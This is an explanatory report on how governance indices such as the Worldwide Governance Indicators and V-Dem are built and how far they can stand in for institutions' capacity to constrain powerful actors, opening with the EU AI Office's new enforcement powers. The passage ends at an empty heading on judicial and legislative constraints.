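# Governance Indices as Measures of Institutional Capacity to Constrain Powerful Actors

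## What governance indices measure and how a proxy can fail

A governance index scores the quality of a country's government, or of one aspect of it such as the courts or the control of corruption. Most indices combine several ratings, most of which come from experts or survey respondents. The best known are the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which the World Bank publishes every year for more than 200 economies. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets out their six dimensions: voice and accountability (whether citizens can choose their government and hold it to account), political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and the control of corruption. Whether a country's institutions can hold a government, company or other powerful actor to account is harder to observe, so researchers often use such scores as a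 stand-in.

On paper, for example, a regulator in the European Union can stop a large technology company from releasing a dangerous product. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine firms or cut off their access to the EU market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). On 11 September, a spokesman confirmed that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

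Whether it could do so in practice depends on much else, including staffing and leadership. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, had 145 staff, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives an estimate that about 35 people supervise the most capable models and more than 150 are needed. EU pay scales slow the hiring. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The headcount is also uncertain, since AP reported an expansion of 38 people as part of the launch, while Soares describes 38 extra posts as a proposal that still depended on the 2027 EU budget.

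Staff also need a standard to judge against. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office has legal access but enforces against definitions of safety, and even of "frontier", that partly follow the companies' own criteria and know-how. It is also unclear how political pressure will affect enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Office took a cautious first formal step on 29 August by sending a round of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

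Each of these facts is relevant, but none is enough to answer the question. The statute establishes the regulator's authority and the payroll gives some idea of its resources, but only an attempted recall would show whether a company complied. The WGI rate economies one at a time, so a regulator that serves 27 countries has no score of its own.

### State capacity, constraint on power and oversight capacity

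The phrase "strong institutions" conflates two abilities, and a country can have one without the other. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to tax, administer and enforce. Constraint on power is the ability of courts, legislatures, regulators, voters or others to stop or penalise a powerful actor.

A state can have a lot of capacity but face few constraints on its own power. In a 2021 retrospective for Brookings, Daniel Kaufmann, who began the WGI with Aart Kraay, observed that emerging East Asia scores well on government effectiveness but has a major deficit in voice and accountability, while Latin America does relatively well on voice and accountability and less well on effectiveness. His examples of uneven countries include China, Rwanda and most of the Persian Gulf states, where voice and accountability is very weak or has fallen sharply without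 a matching weakness or decline in some other dimensions. The two WGI dimensions are only rough equivalents of capacity and constraint, but the unevenness shows why it matters which powerful actor is to be constrained. A government with an efficient civil service and no independent courts may easily halt a company's product, even though no one in the country can stop the government from acting as it likes.

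Oversight capacity is a narrower concept. It covers the authority, information, expertise, resources and independence that a body needs to supervise a given actor. The AI Office has extensive authority but, on the staffing evidence, few resources. It can draw some expertise from a panel of 60 independent specialists, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), in which the Commission warns that enforcement also depends on member states giving their national authorities enough resources. Even when an agency is weak, a powerful actor may be constrained by something else. For example, Dagens PS mentions that US export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its cyber capabilities, a constraint that an assessment of AI regulators alone would miss.

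### Four kinds of raw data

An expert rating is a score from someone an organisation has chosen for their knowledge of a country. Such ratings dominate the field, partly because they are cheap. Kaufmann and Kraay point out in *Governance Indicators* (2008) that sending a questionnaire to World Bank country economists costs far less than surveying households or firms in a hundred countries. Experts can also judge matters on which the public has little information, such as the details of a national budget process. But experts disagree. The World Bank and the African Development Bank gave the same questionnaire to their own country economists, and the two sets of ratings for transparency, accountability and corruption in the public sector correlate at 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

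Agreement between ratings is not always reassuring either, because rating organisations consult one another's rankings. If one group of experts copies another's mistake, averaging their ratings does not remove it. A mistake shared by several raters or sources in this way is called a correlated error. Correlated errors can also arise without copying, through a halo effect, in which a general impression of a country, based for example on its recent economic growth, pulls a rating up or down. *Governance Matters* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido-Lobatón, 1999), which presented the first WGI, warned that countries with good economic outcomes may receive more favourable ratings.

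Household and firm surveys reach the people who deal with the police, the courts and the licensing office. The wording of the questions matters a good deal. "Has an official asked you for a bribe in the past month?" has a fairly definite answer, whereas "Is corruption widespread?" leaves each respondent to decide what counts as widespread. Beliefs are still worth recording, since a firm that thinks the courts are corrupt is unlikely to use them. But surveys are expensive, and people in authoritarian countries may reasonably be afraid to answer truthfully. Most households would also know little about how a specialised regulator handles a bank or a drug company.

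Administrative records include audits, prosecutions, fines and staff lists, and researchers have long used counts of public events in a similar way. These measures are less objective than they look, because successful corruption leaves few records and the same count can have different explanations. Williams and Siddique (2007), in *The use (and abuse) of governance indicators in economics*, recall that by simple event counts, the United States was the most politically unstable country in the world in the 1960s and 1970s, because so many Americans were demonstrating over civil rights and the Vietnam War. Similarly, a regulator that has never fined anyone may be supervising law-abiding companies, or it may lack the means to catch violations.

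To code laws, a researcher or lawyer checks whether a country has, for example, an independent anti-corruption commission. The resulting data describe what the law provides (de jure) rather than what happens in practice (de facto), and the two can differ greatly. Kaufmann and Kraay examined the 41 countries in the 2006 Global Integrity Index, for which local experts assessed rules and their enforcement. All 41 outlawed taking bribes, and all but three had an anti-corruption commission or something like it. Yet on the WGI's control of corruption measure, the United States ranked 23rd and the Democratic Republic of Congo 200th out of 207 countries.

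The same authors made a sharper comparison for elections, using Global Integrity's scores and a household survey that asked whether elections were free and fair. Global Integrity's de jure scores had a slightly negative correlation with the households' answers, while its experts' scores for how the electoral institutions worked in practice had a correlation of 0.46. Legal codings also involve more judgment than their yes-or-no form suggests. In Kenya in 2007, the constitution included a right to information, but an official secrets act threatened to cancel it, so a coder had to decide whether Kenyans had the right.

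### Latent variables, proxies and validity

Kaufmann and Kraay treat all these kinds of data as imperfect signals of something nobody can observe directly, which statisticians call a latent variable. For example, rulings against the government, the job security of judges and the opinions of lawyers all carry some information about judicial independence. The WGI estimate latent variables with an Unobserved Components Model (UCM), which combines their sources into one estimate with a margin of error. V-Dem, an academic project on democracy, uses an item response model, which allows raters to differ in strictness and reliability.

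A proxy is a quantity that a researcher measures in place of the one they want, as when the number of police officers stands in for public safety. In the early 1990s, growth economists wanted to know whether secure property rights make countries richer. They had no direct measure of property rights, so they used counts of coups, revolutions and political assassinations. Knack and Keefer (1995), in *Institutions and Economic Performance*, compared four countries to show why this proxy failed. Malawi and France both averaged zero coups and revolutions a year over 1974–1988, and Zambia and Italy both averaged 0.07, but few people would have thought an investor's property equally safe in all four. On a composite of investor-risk ratings, where higher is safer, France scored 46.5 and Italy 38.2, while Malawi scored 25.6 and Zambia 20.

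The error was systematic, so a larger sample would not have corrected it. The dictators who repress dissent most effectively may also be the ones who avoid coups, and they may protect property the least. A low number of coups could therefore reflect either secure institutions or a lack of them. Any measure of oversight that relies on the absence of visible conflict risks the same error.

Construct validity is the degree to which an index measures the concept in its name, and coups had poor construct validity as an index of property rights. Discriminant validity is the degree to which the data can tell indices of different concepts apart. Freedom House, an American advocacy organisation, publishes ratings of political freedom and civil liberties that have poor discriminant validity. They correlate at 0.97 in Knack and Keefer's data, so Knack and Keefer added them together. Predictive validity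 is the degree to which a score forecasts the outcomes it should, as a political-risk rating would if it worsened before a government seized foreign assets. An index can do well on one test and badly on another. Ratings with a strong halo from past growth might predict future growth quite well, because growth tends to persist, yet contain little information about institutions.

The type of scale limits how a score can be used. On an interval scale, only differences are meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too, and an agency with 40 inspectors has twice as many as one with 20. Since 2025 the WGI have included scores from 0 to 100, which Jiang and colleagues anchor to fixed benchmark countries. The zero is a reference point, so a country at 80 is not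 twice as well governed as one at 40. Equal intervals are also an assumption. Knack and Keefer allowed for the possibility that only the order of countries was reliable, and recalculated their correlations from ranks. Most changed little, but the correlation between their investor ratings and coups went from −0.42 to −0.53.

### From investor ratings to the first WGI

For a long time researchers had little data besides event counts. The political scientist Douglas Hibbs used them in 1973 for what Williams and Siddique call the first major empirical work on political instability and the economy. Freedom House has published ratings of political systems since that year, and Ted Gurr's Polity database, which includes a measure of limits on the executive, dates from 1974.

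Separately, companies began selling ratings to foreign investors, who wanted to know whether a government would seize their assets or break their contracts. Business Environmental Risk Intelligence (BERI) was rating countries by 1972 and the International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) by 1982. Knack and Keefer brought these ratings into growth economics. They added up five ICRG ratings (expropriation risk, rule of law, repudiation of contracts, corruption and quality of the bureaucracy) and four from BERI, and found a greater effect on growth and investment than earlier studies had found using coups or Freedom House scores. Many economists then adopted the same ratings.

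The ratings reflected the concerns of the investors who bought them. Williams and Siddique note that domestic firms may face different problems from foreign investors, and that a rating company has reason to concentrate on the large markets its clients care about, which leaves small countries' scores more prone to error. An annual subscription to the ICRG on CD-ROM cost $4,500 in 1999, and Kaufmann and colleagues thought that companies' ability to keep selling ratings at such prices was convincing evidence that the ratings contained useful information. These sales are decent evidence that the ratings were useful to investors, but much weaker evidence that they can measure checks on investors and companies.

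The first WGI, in October 1999, drew on a database of more than 300 measures from expert polls and surveys. Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido-Lobatón sorted a subset of them, with data for 1997 and 1998, into six clusters and produced aggregate scores for between 155 and 173 countries, depending on the cluster. The cluster they called "regulatory burden" is now regulatory quality, and "graft" is now control of corruption. "Regulatory burden" combined price controls and excessive regulation of trade with inadequate bank supervision, so a country could lose points for either too much regulation or too little. The paper also claimed that better governance greatly increases income. After correcting statistically for the possibility that wealth improves governance, it estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in any of the six scores multiplies income per head by two and a half to four.

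### Who uses the scores

The WGI provide scores for many countries, each with a margin of error, and came to be used well beyond growth economics. *Measuring Governance* (Oman and Arndt, 2010) described investors, aid agencies, academics and the media using governance indices for analysis and decisions, with "far-reaching consequences for developing countries". The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, makes aid conditional partly on WGI scores, and the World Bank consulted it on the 2025 revision of the WGI. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch use governance scores when they rate government debt.

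When money depends on a governance score, governments have a reason to care about the score itself. Kaufmann and Kraay worried most about indicators that code a country's laws, because a government can pass a statute purely to satisfy a donor's indicator. They called the result "reform illusion". Perception scores are harder to manipulate this way, but also harder to connect to anything a government has done. The World Bank recommends the WGI for broad comparisons between countries and over time, and warns that they are often "too coarse" for designing particular reforms.

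## How the Worldwide Governance Indicators are calculated

The World Bank defines governance as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised". Jiang and colleagues divide this into three areas, each with two of the six WGI dimensions, all of which measure perceptions.

The first area is how a country selects, monitors and replaces its governments. Voice and accountability covers how far citizens can take part in choosing their government, including the integrity of elections, and their means of holding it to account, such as access to information, oversight bodies within government and a robust media. Political stability covers how secure political power is and how likely someone is to challenge or change it by violent, coercive or unconstitutional means. A long-lived government does not necessarily score well. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked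 Questions*, the United States' score fell between 2000 and 2002 because the attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism seem more likely, although its political process had not changed.

The second area is the government's capacity to make and carry out sound policies. Government effectiveness covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking, and whether people find the government's decisions credible. Regulatory quality covers only the ability to design and implement regulations and policies "that promote private sector development".

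The third area is respect for the institutions that govern economic and social life. Rule of law covers how far people follow society's rules, as well as contracts, property rights, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime. Control of corruption covers how far people use public power for private gain, including petty bribes, grand corruption and the capture of the state by elites and private interests.

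The World Bank does not add the six scores together, because an overall score would be too broad to interpret. The six scores are also correlated, partly because many sources contribute to several dimensions, and this correlation would make it hard to calculate a margin of error for the total.

### Choosing the sources

The WGI team compiles existing ratings from other organisations and other departments of the World Bank, and collects no data of its own. Since December 2025 it has used six criteria to choose sources. A source must contain perceptions relevant to at least one dimension, consist of original data, cover several countries, appear regularly and have well-documented methods. Its producer must also be independent of any single national government.

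Some well-known data sources do not meet these criteria. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index does not qualify because the organisation compiles it from other people's ratings, but its household survey, the Global Corruption Barometer, does qualify. The World Values Survey covers more than 100 economies but is too infrequent, since about eight years usually pass between surveys of the same country.

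The World Bank applies the criteria on documentation and independence with some latitude. Commercial companies may show their full documentation only to subscribers, and the World Bank's public files contain these companies' data only as an average for each dimension, so outsiders cannot use the files to check how a company answered a particular question. The World Bank also counts development banks, including itself, as independent. Its country economists rate the policies and institutions of poorer borrowers in the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment (CPIA). These ratings help to decide how much cheap lending each country receives, and they also go into the WGI.

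The current list has 35 sources: 14 surveys and 21 expert assessments. Four of the surveys cover firms, including the World Economic Forum's poll of senior managers. Nine cover households, either in one region (Afrobarometer, for example) or worldwide (the Gallup World Poll). The remaining survey, the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, combines household interviews with questionnaires for lawyers and academics. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and academic institutes produce 12 of the expert assessments, including those of Freedom House, Reporters Without Borders and V-Dem. Multilateral organisations produce five. Four commercial companies produce the rest: the Economist Intelligence Unit, S&P Global, the PRS Group (which publishes the ICRG ratings that Knack and Keefer used) and Crisis24 (which assesses security risks for businesses and travellers).

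No country's scores draw on anywhere near all 35 sources. Three sources have ended and count only for the years they covered, so 32 contribute to the scores for 2024. Many of those 32 are regional. The Arab Barometer has covered 16 economies and Latinobarómetro 18, compared with 211 for Crisis24 and 210 for S&P Global. The typical country's score has recently drawn on about nine sources, and the World Bank publishes a score even where it has only one. All eight sources that have covered more than 170 economies are expert assessments, so the scores of a small country that the big surveys miss depend almost entirely on experts.

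The mix of source types also differs by dimension. The table shows each type's share of the country–year observations between 1996 and 2024, calculated from Jiang and colleagues' counts. There are about 264,000 observations in all.

| Dimension | Household and firm surveys | Experts: multilateral organisations | Experts: NGOs and academic institutes | Experts: commercial companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
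| Voice and accountability | 19% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| Political stability | 14% | none | 40% | 46% |
| Government effectiveness | 33% | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| Regulatory quality | 19% | 19% | 25% | 37% |
| Rule of law | 24% | 10% | 41% | 25% |
| Control of corruption | 33% | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| All six | 23% | 11% | 34% | 32% |

Experts supply more than three-quarters of the observations. For voice and accountability, about half come from NGOs and academic institutes, many of which exist to promote civil liberties or democracy. For government effectiveness, these groups supply a tenth, and the largest suppliers are companies that sell risk ratings to businesses. When a country scores much better on one of these two dimensions than on the other, part of the gap may come from the difference in raters. The shares only roughly indicate influence, because the statistical model gives some sources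 much more weight than others.

### From questionnaires to one value per source

Most sources cover far more than governance, so the WGI team first selects the relevant questions. For example, the World Economic Forum also asks managers about innovation and infrastructure, and the team ignores those answers. The team takes only two components, investment and finance, from the Heritage Foundation's Index of Economic Freedom. More than 400 individual indicators remain.

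The team then assigns each indicator to one dimension or, since 2025, to two if its content fits both. The CPIA rating for transparency, accountability and corruption in the public sector now counts towards both voice and accountability and control of corruption. A World Economic Forum question on property rights counts towards both regulatory quality and rule of law. The team also splits up composite measures that are too broad. For example, one African measure of access to information contains 13 questions. Those on press freedom now count towards voice and accountability, those on government agencies' websites towards government effectiveness, and those on officials' asset declarations towards control of corruption.

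Both changes put indicators where they fit better. But using one indicator in two dimensions also makes the two scores more alike, whatever the true relationship between the dimensions. Anyone who tests whether the six dimensions differ has to allow for this.

The team then converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, on which higher is better, by subtracting the lowest possible answer and dividing by the range. On a question with answers from 1 to 4, a 2 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. If a source has several questions on one dimension, the team averages them into a single value. For example, if a country's rescaled answers to a source's three questions on the rule of law are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, the source's value for that country is 0.5. A source therefore doesn't gain influence by asking more questions. Within a source, a question about judges' independence counts the same as one about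 street crime if both belong to the rule of law.

Many sources do not publish every year, so the team reuses each source's latest value until a new one appears, a method called last observation carried forward. The Asian Barometer survey runs every three to five years, so a country's 2024 score may include household responses from 2020. The team does not carry old values forward when a producer replaces a series with a fundamentally different one, as when the Africa Integrity Indicators succeeded the Global Integrity Index in 2012.

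The World Bank defends the practice by arguing that perceptions change slowly and that scores would otherwise jump whenever a source dropped out for a year. The practice also makes the estimates somewhat more precise, but it delays the effect of sudden events on the scores. If a government dismisses its supreme court a month after a household survey, the earlier answers continue to count until the next survey.

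### The Unobserved Components Model

At this point every source has a value between 0 and 1 for each country it covers, but a 0.9 from one source may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another. Some raters use the whole scale, while others give almost everyone a high mark. The UCM corrects for this, and also estimates how far to trust each source. The World Bank runs it separately for each dimension. Its equation is

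y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is the value a source gives a country in a given year, and g is the latent variable, the country's true level of governance on that dimension. g is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely countries differ from one another. ε is the source's error in rating the country. α is the value the source would give, on average, to a country where g is zero, and β is how much the source's value rises when g rises by one unit.

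Subtracting α from y and dividing by β gives g + ε, the source's signal about the country in units of governance. Suppose a generous source has an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.1, while a stricter source that uses more of the scale has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2. If both give a country 0.9, the signal is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.1 = 1 from the generous source and (0.9 − 0.5)/0.2 = 2 from the stricter one, so the same score indicates much better governance when it comes from the stricter source.

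In the model, g follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across countries, with a standard deviation of one. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a variance, σ², that differs by source and is higher for less reliable sources. Some of the error comes from experts' mistakes or from chance in who answered a survey. The rest comes from sources measuring something different from the intended concept. A source that measures corruption among elected politicians perfectly could still be a poor guide to corruption as a whole, because it leaves out unelected officials. Each source has a single σ² for all countries, so the model makes no allowance for raters who know some countries much better than others.

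To combine the signals, the World Bank gives each source a weight equal to its precision (1/σ²) divided by one plus the total precision of all the country's sources. The table shows the calculation for an invented country with three sources, in a year when the global average of g is zero.

| Source | Error variance (σ²) | Precision (1/σ²) | Weight | Signal | Weight × signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
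| A | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 7 | 0.875 | | 1.0 |

The precisions add up to 7, and adding the extra 1 gives a divisor of 8. Source A therefore has a weight of 4/8, B of 2/8 and C of 1/8. Multiplying each signal by its weight and adding up the results gives an estimate of 1.0, or one standard deviation above the global average.

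The weights add up to 0.875 rather than one because the model also uses the prior knowledge that most countries are not far from the global average. This prior knowledge has a variance of one, the variance of g across countries, so its precision is also one, which accounts for the extra one in the divisor. The remaining eighth of the weight goes to the global average, which is zero here and so adds nothing. Scaling the three weights up to total one would give an estimate of 1.14. The model reduces this to 1.0 because high signals are more likely than low ones to contain a positive error.

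This pull towards the average is stronger for countries with less evidence. If source C were the only source, its weight would be 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and its signal of 1.6 would produce an estimate of 0.8. A poorly covered country with excellent or terrible courts will therefore tend to appear closer to average than it is.

The standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, is one over the square root of the same divisor. For the country with three sources, it is 1/√8, or about 0.35. Multiplying by 1.64 gives a 90% margin of error of about ±0.58. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% probability that the country's true level of governance lies between 0.42 and 1.58. With source C alone, the margin would be twice as wide, at ±1.16.

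The formula for the standard error does not include the signals. Suppose the three sources had given signals of 2.0, −0.4 and 0.8. The estimate would again be 1.0 and the margin again ±0.58, even though A and B now disagree sharply about the country. When the World Bank explains that margins are smaller when sources agree, it is referring to agreement across all countries, which determines each σ². To see whether the raters disagree about a particular country, readers have to look at the underlying data, which the World Bank publishes.

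### How the model judges a source's reliability

Because the true value of g is unknown, the World Bank infers each source's errors from how closely the sources correlate with one another. For sources that cover all regions and income levels, it estimates α, β and σ² by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. A source that correlates strongly with the others gets a low σ² and a high weight. Sources with relatively large weights include the Economist Intelligence Unit, S&P Global, the World Justice Project and the CPIA ratings of the World Bank and the African Development Bank. However, the weighting makes little difference to the scores, since a simple average of the standardised sources correlates at 0.97 or more with the model's estimates.

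A source gets more weight when it agrees with the others, even if they agree because of a shared mistake. The formulas are valid only if the sources' errors are unrelated. If a fourth source with the same error variance as A joined the three in the table, total precision would rise from 7 to 11, the divisor would rise from 8 to 12, and the margin would shrink from ±0.58 to ±0.47. The margin would shrink just as much if the fourth source's experts had copied source A, although there would be no new information. The World Bank tries to limit the problem by excluding expert assessments that explicitly draw on other sources, but this does not exclude experts who read the same newspapers.

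The World Bank cannot assume that the average country in a regional source, such as the Arab Barometer, is average for the world, so it scales these sources differently. It first estimates g from the global sources alone. It then runs a regression, which finds the straight line that best relates the regional source's values to those estimates, and takes α, β and σ² from the result. This puts a survey of 16 economies on the same scale as a rating of 200 economies, but it also means that the World Bank judges regional sources by how closely they agree with global ones. If households in a region knew something about their courts that global raters had missed, the model would treat the difference as error in the household survey and reduce its weight.

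### The revision of December 2025

A new team at the World Bank took over the WGI in 2025 and reviewed the method. According to the World Bank's *Project updates*, it set up an advisory committee in February to consider the choice of sources, the dimensions and the statistical model. The committee grew from 11 members to 16. They included V-Dem's head of methodology, the chief executive of Afrobarometer and Gallup's global research director, whose organisations all supply data to the WGI. The committee endorsed the six dimensions, and the World Bank kept the UCM with some modifications.

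In the old version of the model, the World Bank estimated α, β and σ² separately for each year and set that year's global average of g to zero, so a country's score showed only its position relative to the rest of the world. If governance had improved by the same amount everywhere, no score would have changed. A country whose governance stayed the same while others improved would have appeared to decline.

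In the new version, each source has one α, one β and one σ² for all years from 1996 to 2024. The global average can change from year to year but must average zero over the full period. A country's estimate is now the global average for that year plus the weighted sum of each signal's deviation from that average. If the global average in the three-source example were 0.1 instead of zero, the same signals would give an estimate of about 1.01, because the global average has an eighth of the weight.

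Without this restriction, Jiang and colleagues found that regulatory quality has improved the most globally since 1996. Government effectiveness also rose, mainly until about 2016, and seems to have declined slightly after 2020. The global averages for voice and accountability and for political stability rose modestly in the early years and then fell back, while rule of law and control of corruption show no clear trend.

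The accuracy of these trends depends on raters having kept the same standards for almost thirty years. Under the old method, if a source's experts gradually became more lenient with everyone, the yearly α would absorb the change. Now that α is fixed, leniency that spreads across many sources looks the same as better government. If experts instead came to expect more of governments as technology improved, governance could appear to worsen when it hadn't.

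#### Scores from 0 to 100

The original estimates usually lie between about −2.5 and 2.5, a scale most readers find hard to interpret. The World Bank still publishes them but now also converts them to a scale from 0 to 100. To fix the ends of the new scale, it invents two countries. One gets the best possible value, 1, from every globally representative source, and the other gets the worst, 0. The World Bank runs both through the model, sets their results to 100 and 0, and rescales the estimates for real countries linearly between them.

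Suppose that the two invented countries had estimates of 3 and −3. The country in the worked example, with an estimate of 1.0, would be two-thirds of the way up the scale and score about 67. Its margin of ±0.58 would become about ±10 points, so its true score would probably lie between 57 and 76. Some published intervals would extend beyond the scale, so the World Bank cuts them off at 0 or 100.

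Because the benchmarks do not move, a score of 60 marks the same point on the scale in 2004 and 2024. Comparing scores across dimensions is riskier. The global average is in the low to mid-60s for political stability and at or slightly below 50 for control of corruption, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that corruption has the most room for improvement. But the top of each scale depends on the best answer the questionnaires allow. If the risk companies' best category for political stability is easy to reach, while their best category for corruption requires a country to have none, average scores will differ for that reason too.

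#### Sources and political indicators

The World Bank dropped three sources under the stricter criteria. Two of them, the US State Department's report on human trafficking and the French development agency's database of institutions, were each produced by a single national government. The third, a survey of corruption in Asia by the company Political and Economic Risk Consultancy, was designed more to assess individual countries in detail than to compare them. The World Bank also added three household surveys (the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the EU's Eurobarometer), partly to improve representation of the Global South.

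The team also removed 27 political indicators from voice and accountability and political stability. It reviewed the research on each political theme and kept the themes with a well-documented link to economic or development outcomes. For example, it kept media freedom because studies associate it with lower corruption and better government responses to shocks. It dropped the right to assemble and associate peacefully because the evidence for its economic effects is "relatively modest and context-dependent". The team also dropped satisfaction with democracy and broad social consensus, which it judged too vague to reveal much about institutions, and international conflict, which may be largely outside a government's control.

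This was the team's own decision and did not come out of the advisory committee's deliberations. The same is true of the 0–100 scale.

Removing the 27 indicators had little overall effect on the scores. Across countries, scores with and without them correlate at 0.99. This is good evidence that the overall ranking of countries is largely unchanged, so a researcher comparing large groups of countries can probably ignore the removal. The correlation is weaker evidence about any single country. If a government banned protests but left elections and newspapers alone, its score could now be noticeably too high, and one such case among 200 would barely affect the correlation.

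Under the selection rule, a freedom that does nothing for growth would not count, even though it may be an important check on a government. And if the team keeps indicators because studies link them to development, a later finding that voice and accountability is associated with development is less informative.

The World Bank recalculated every score back to 1996 to make the series consistent, so researchers should avoid combining new figures with those downloaded before December 2025. Jiang and colleagues compared the old and new estimates for 2023 and found that changes to the sources and indicators explained most of the differences in five dimensions. In the sixth, regulatory quality, the new model had the larger effect. The code is public, and according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2026), a separate World Bank team verified that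 the results can be reproduced. This check covered the calculations but not the accuracy of the ratings.

### The 2026 update

The first annual update under the new method came out in autumn 2026. The WGI now include estimates and 0–100 scores through 2025 for all six dimensions, according to the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026). The World Bank added the new figures to the World Development Indicators, its general database of development statistics, on 8 October. The announcement gives no global averages for 2025, names no countries that rose or fell, and does not discuss the method.

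In 2025, Jiang and colleagues expected to keep each source's α, β and σ² unchanged until the next major revision. If the World Bank followed that plan, the 2025 scores use the same conversion and error variances as the 2024 scores. A country's score could then change because raters or survey respondents changed their minds, the set of sources changed, or the global average moved. Most year-to-year changes are smaller than the margins of error, so a small change in 2025 is not good evidence that a country's institutions changed.

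## How indices of checks on executive power are built

The WGI spread checks on government across several dimensions, so researchers who want to measure those checks specifically usually use one of four other sources. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) asks experts what would happen if officials broke the law. Polity places each country's executive in one of seven categories. Witold Henisz's political constraint index is calculated from the number of institutions that can veto a policy and the parties that control them. The World Justice Project surveys households and lawyers.

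### V-Dem's questions and experts

V-Dem, whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg, publishes more than 500 indicators, some of which go back to 1789. For one indicator, experts rate how likely the legislature would be in practice to investigate "unconstitutional, illegal, or unethical activity" by the executive. For another, they rate how likely other bodies, such as a public prosecutor or an ombudsman, would be to do so. They choose one of five answers, from extremely unlikely to nearly certain.

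Because the question is hypothetical, a country with no investigations can still score well if experts think misconduct would have led to one. This avoids the main problem with counting cases, but experts may have to judge how institutions would respond to an event that has never happened.

V-Dem's *Methodology v16* sets a target of five experts for each topic in each country. At least three should be nationals or permanent residents, except where few independent experts live in the country or taking part would put them at risk. V-Dem rejects people with close ties to political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks. About 70% of its experts work at universities. It keeps their names secret for their safety and because governments have an incentive to influence the ratings. Outsiders can download individual ratings but cannot check who gave them.

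V-Dem's March 2026 edition had an average of 5.1 experts per topic and country. *V-Dem Methodology v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) gave a higher average of 5.6 for the previous edition. With an average this close to the target, some countries must fall below it. V-Dem strongly advises against using scores from three or fewer experts.

### From five answers to one estimate

Two experts can see the same facts and still give different answers, because one person's "likely" may be another's "as likely as not". V-Dem's item response model treats each expert's perception as the true level of oversight, z, plus an error. The expert then gives the answer whose range contains that perception, but each expert has their own thresholds between answers. The probability that an expert answers "likely" or better is

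P = Φ((z − τ)/σ)

Here τ is the expert's threshold for "likely", σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose a country's true level is 0.6 and two experts both have a σ of 0.5. The probability of answering "likely" or better is Φ(0.4), or about 66%, for a lenient expert with a threshold of 0.4, and Φ(−0.6), or about 27%, for a strict expert with a threshold of 0.9. Because an average of raw answers would depend on which expert V-Dem recruited, the model estimates the thresholds and corrects for them.

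V-Dem's model estimates z, τ and σ together from the pattern of agreement among experts. As in the UCM, raters who tend to agree with others have more influence, which improves the estimates only if the others are right. Unlike the WGI's margins of error, V-Dem's also widen when experts disagree about a particular country.

#### Comparing experts across countries

Most experts rate only one country, which makes their strictness hard to identify. If all five experts on one country answer "likely" and all five on another answer "as likely as not", the first country may have better oversight or more lenient experts. When nobody has rated both countries, the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

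V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over the same period. Its methodology lists about 600 of these "bridge coders" in one passage and 700 in another, and they rate 2.5 countries on average. Another 350 experts rated several countries for a single date, 1 January 2012. Since 2020, V-Dem has used these single-date ratings only to estimate experts' strictness and reliability, and no longer counts them directly towards a country's score.

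Experts also rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases. A vignette might describe a country where the state auditor reports that a minister has misused public money, but the minister stays in office and prosecutors open no case. All the experts who rate it have the same information, so differences in their answers reflect different thresholds. In 2015–2016, V-Dem sent its first 116 vignettes, covering 31 questions, to 599 experts from 94 countries. It has since added vignettes for almost every question that experts answer.

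The vignettes are optional, and experts who agree to complete them typically receive them for only a fifth of their questions. The vignettes also cannot reveal every bias, because an expert who is strict about an invented minister may be more forgiving towards a real one from a party they support.

In V-Dem's own tests, bridge coding did not fully solve the problem of comparing countries. V-Dem therefore also combines consecutive years into one observation when none of a country's experts changed a rating, which gives the bridge coders more influence. The model also accounts for an expert's own country when estimating thresholds, since domestic experts tend to be harsher.

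The UCM pulls the scores of countries with little evidence towards the global average. V-Dem's model instead starts from the average of the country's own raw ratings, weighted by the experts' stated confidence, so it is less likely to make an exceptional country look ordinary. However, the raw average also reflects how strictly the experts rate. If few bridge coders or vignettes link their ratings to those of experts elsewhere, some of that strictness will probably remain in the score.

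#### Judicial, legislative and other constraints

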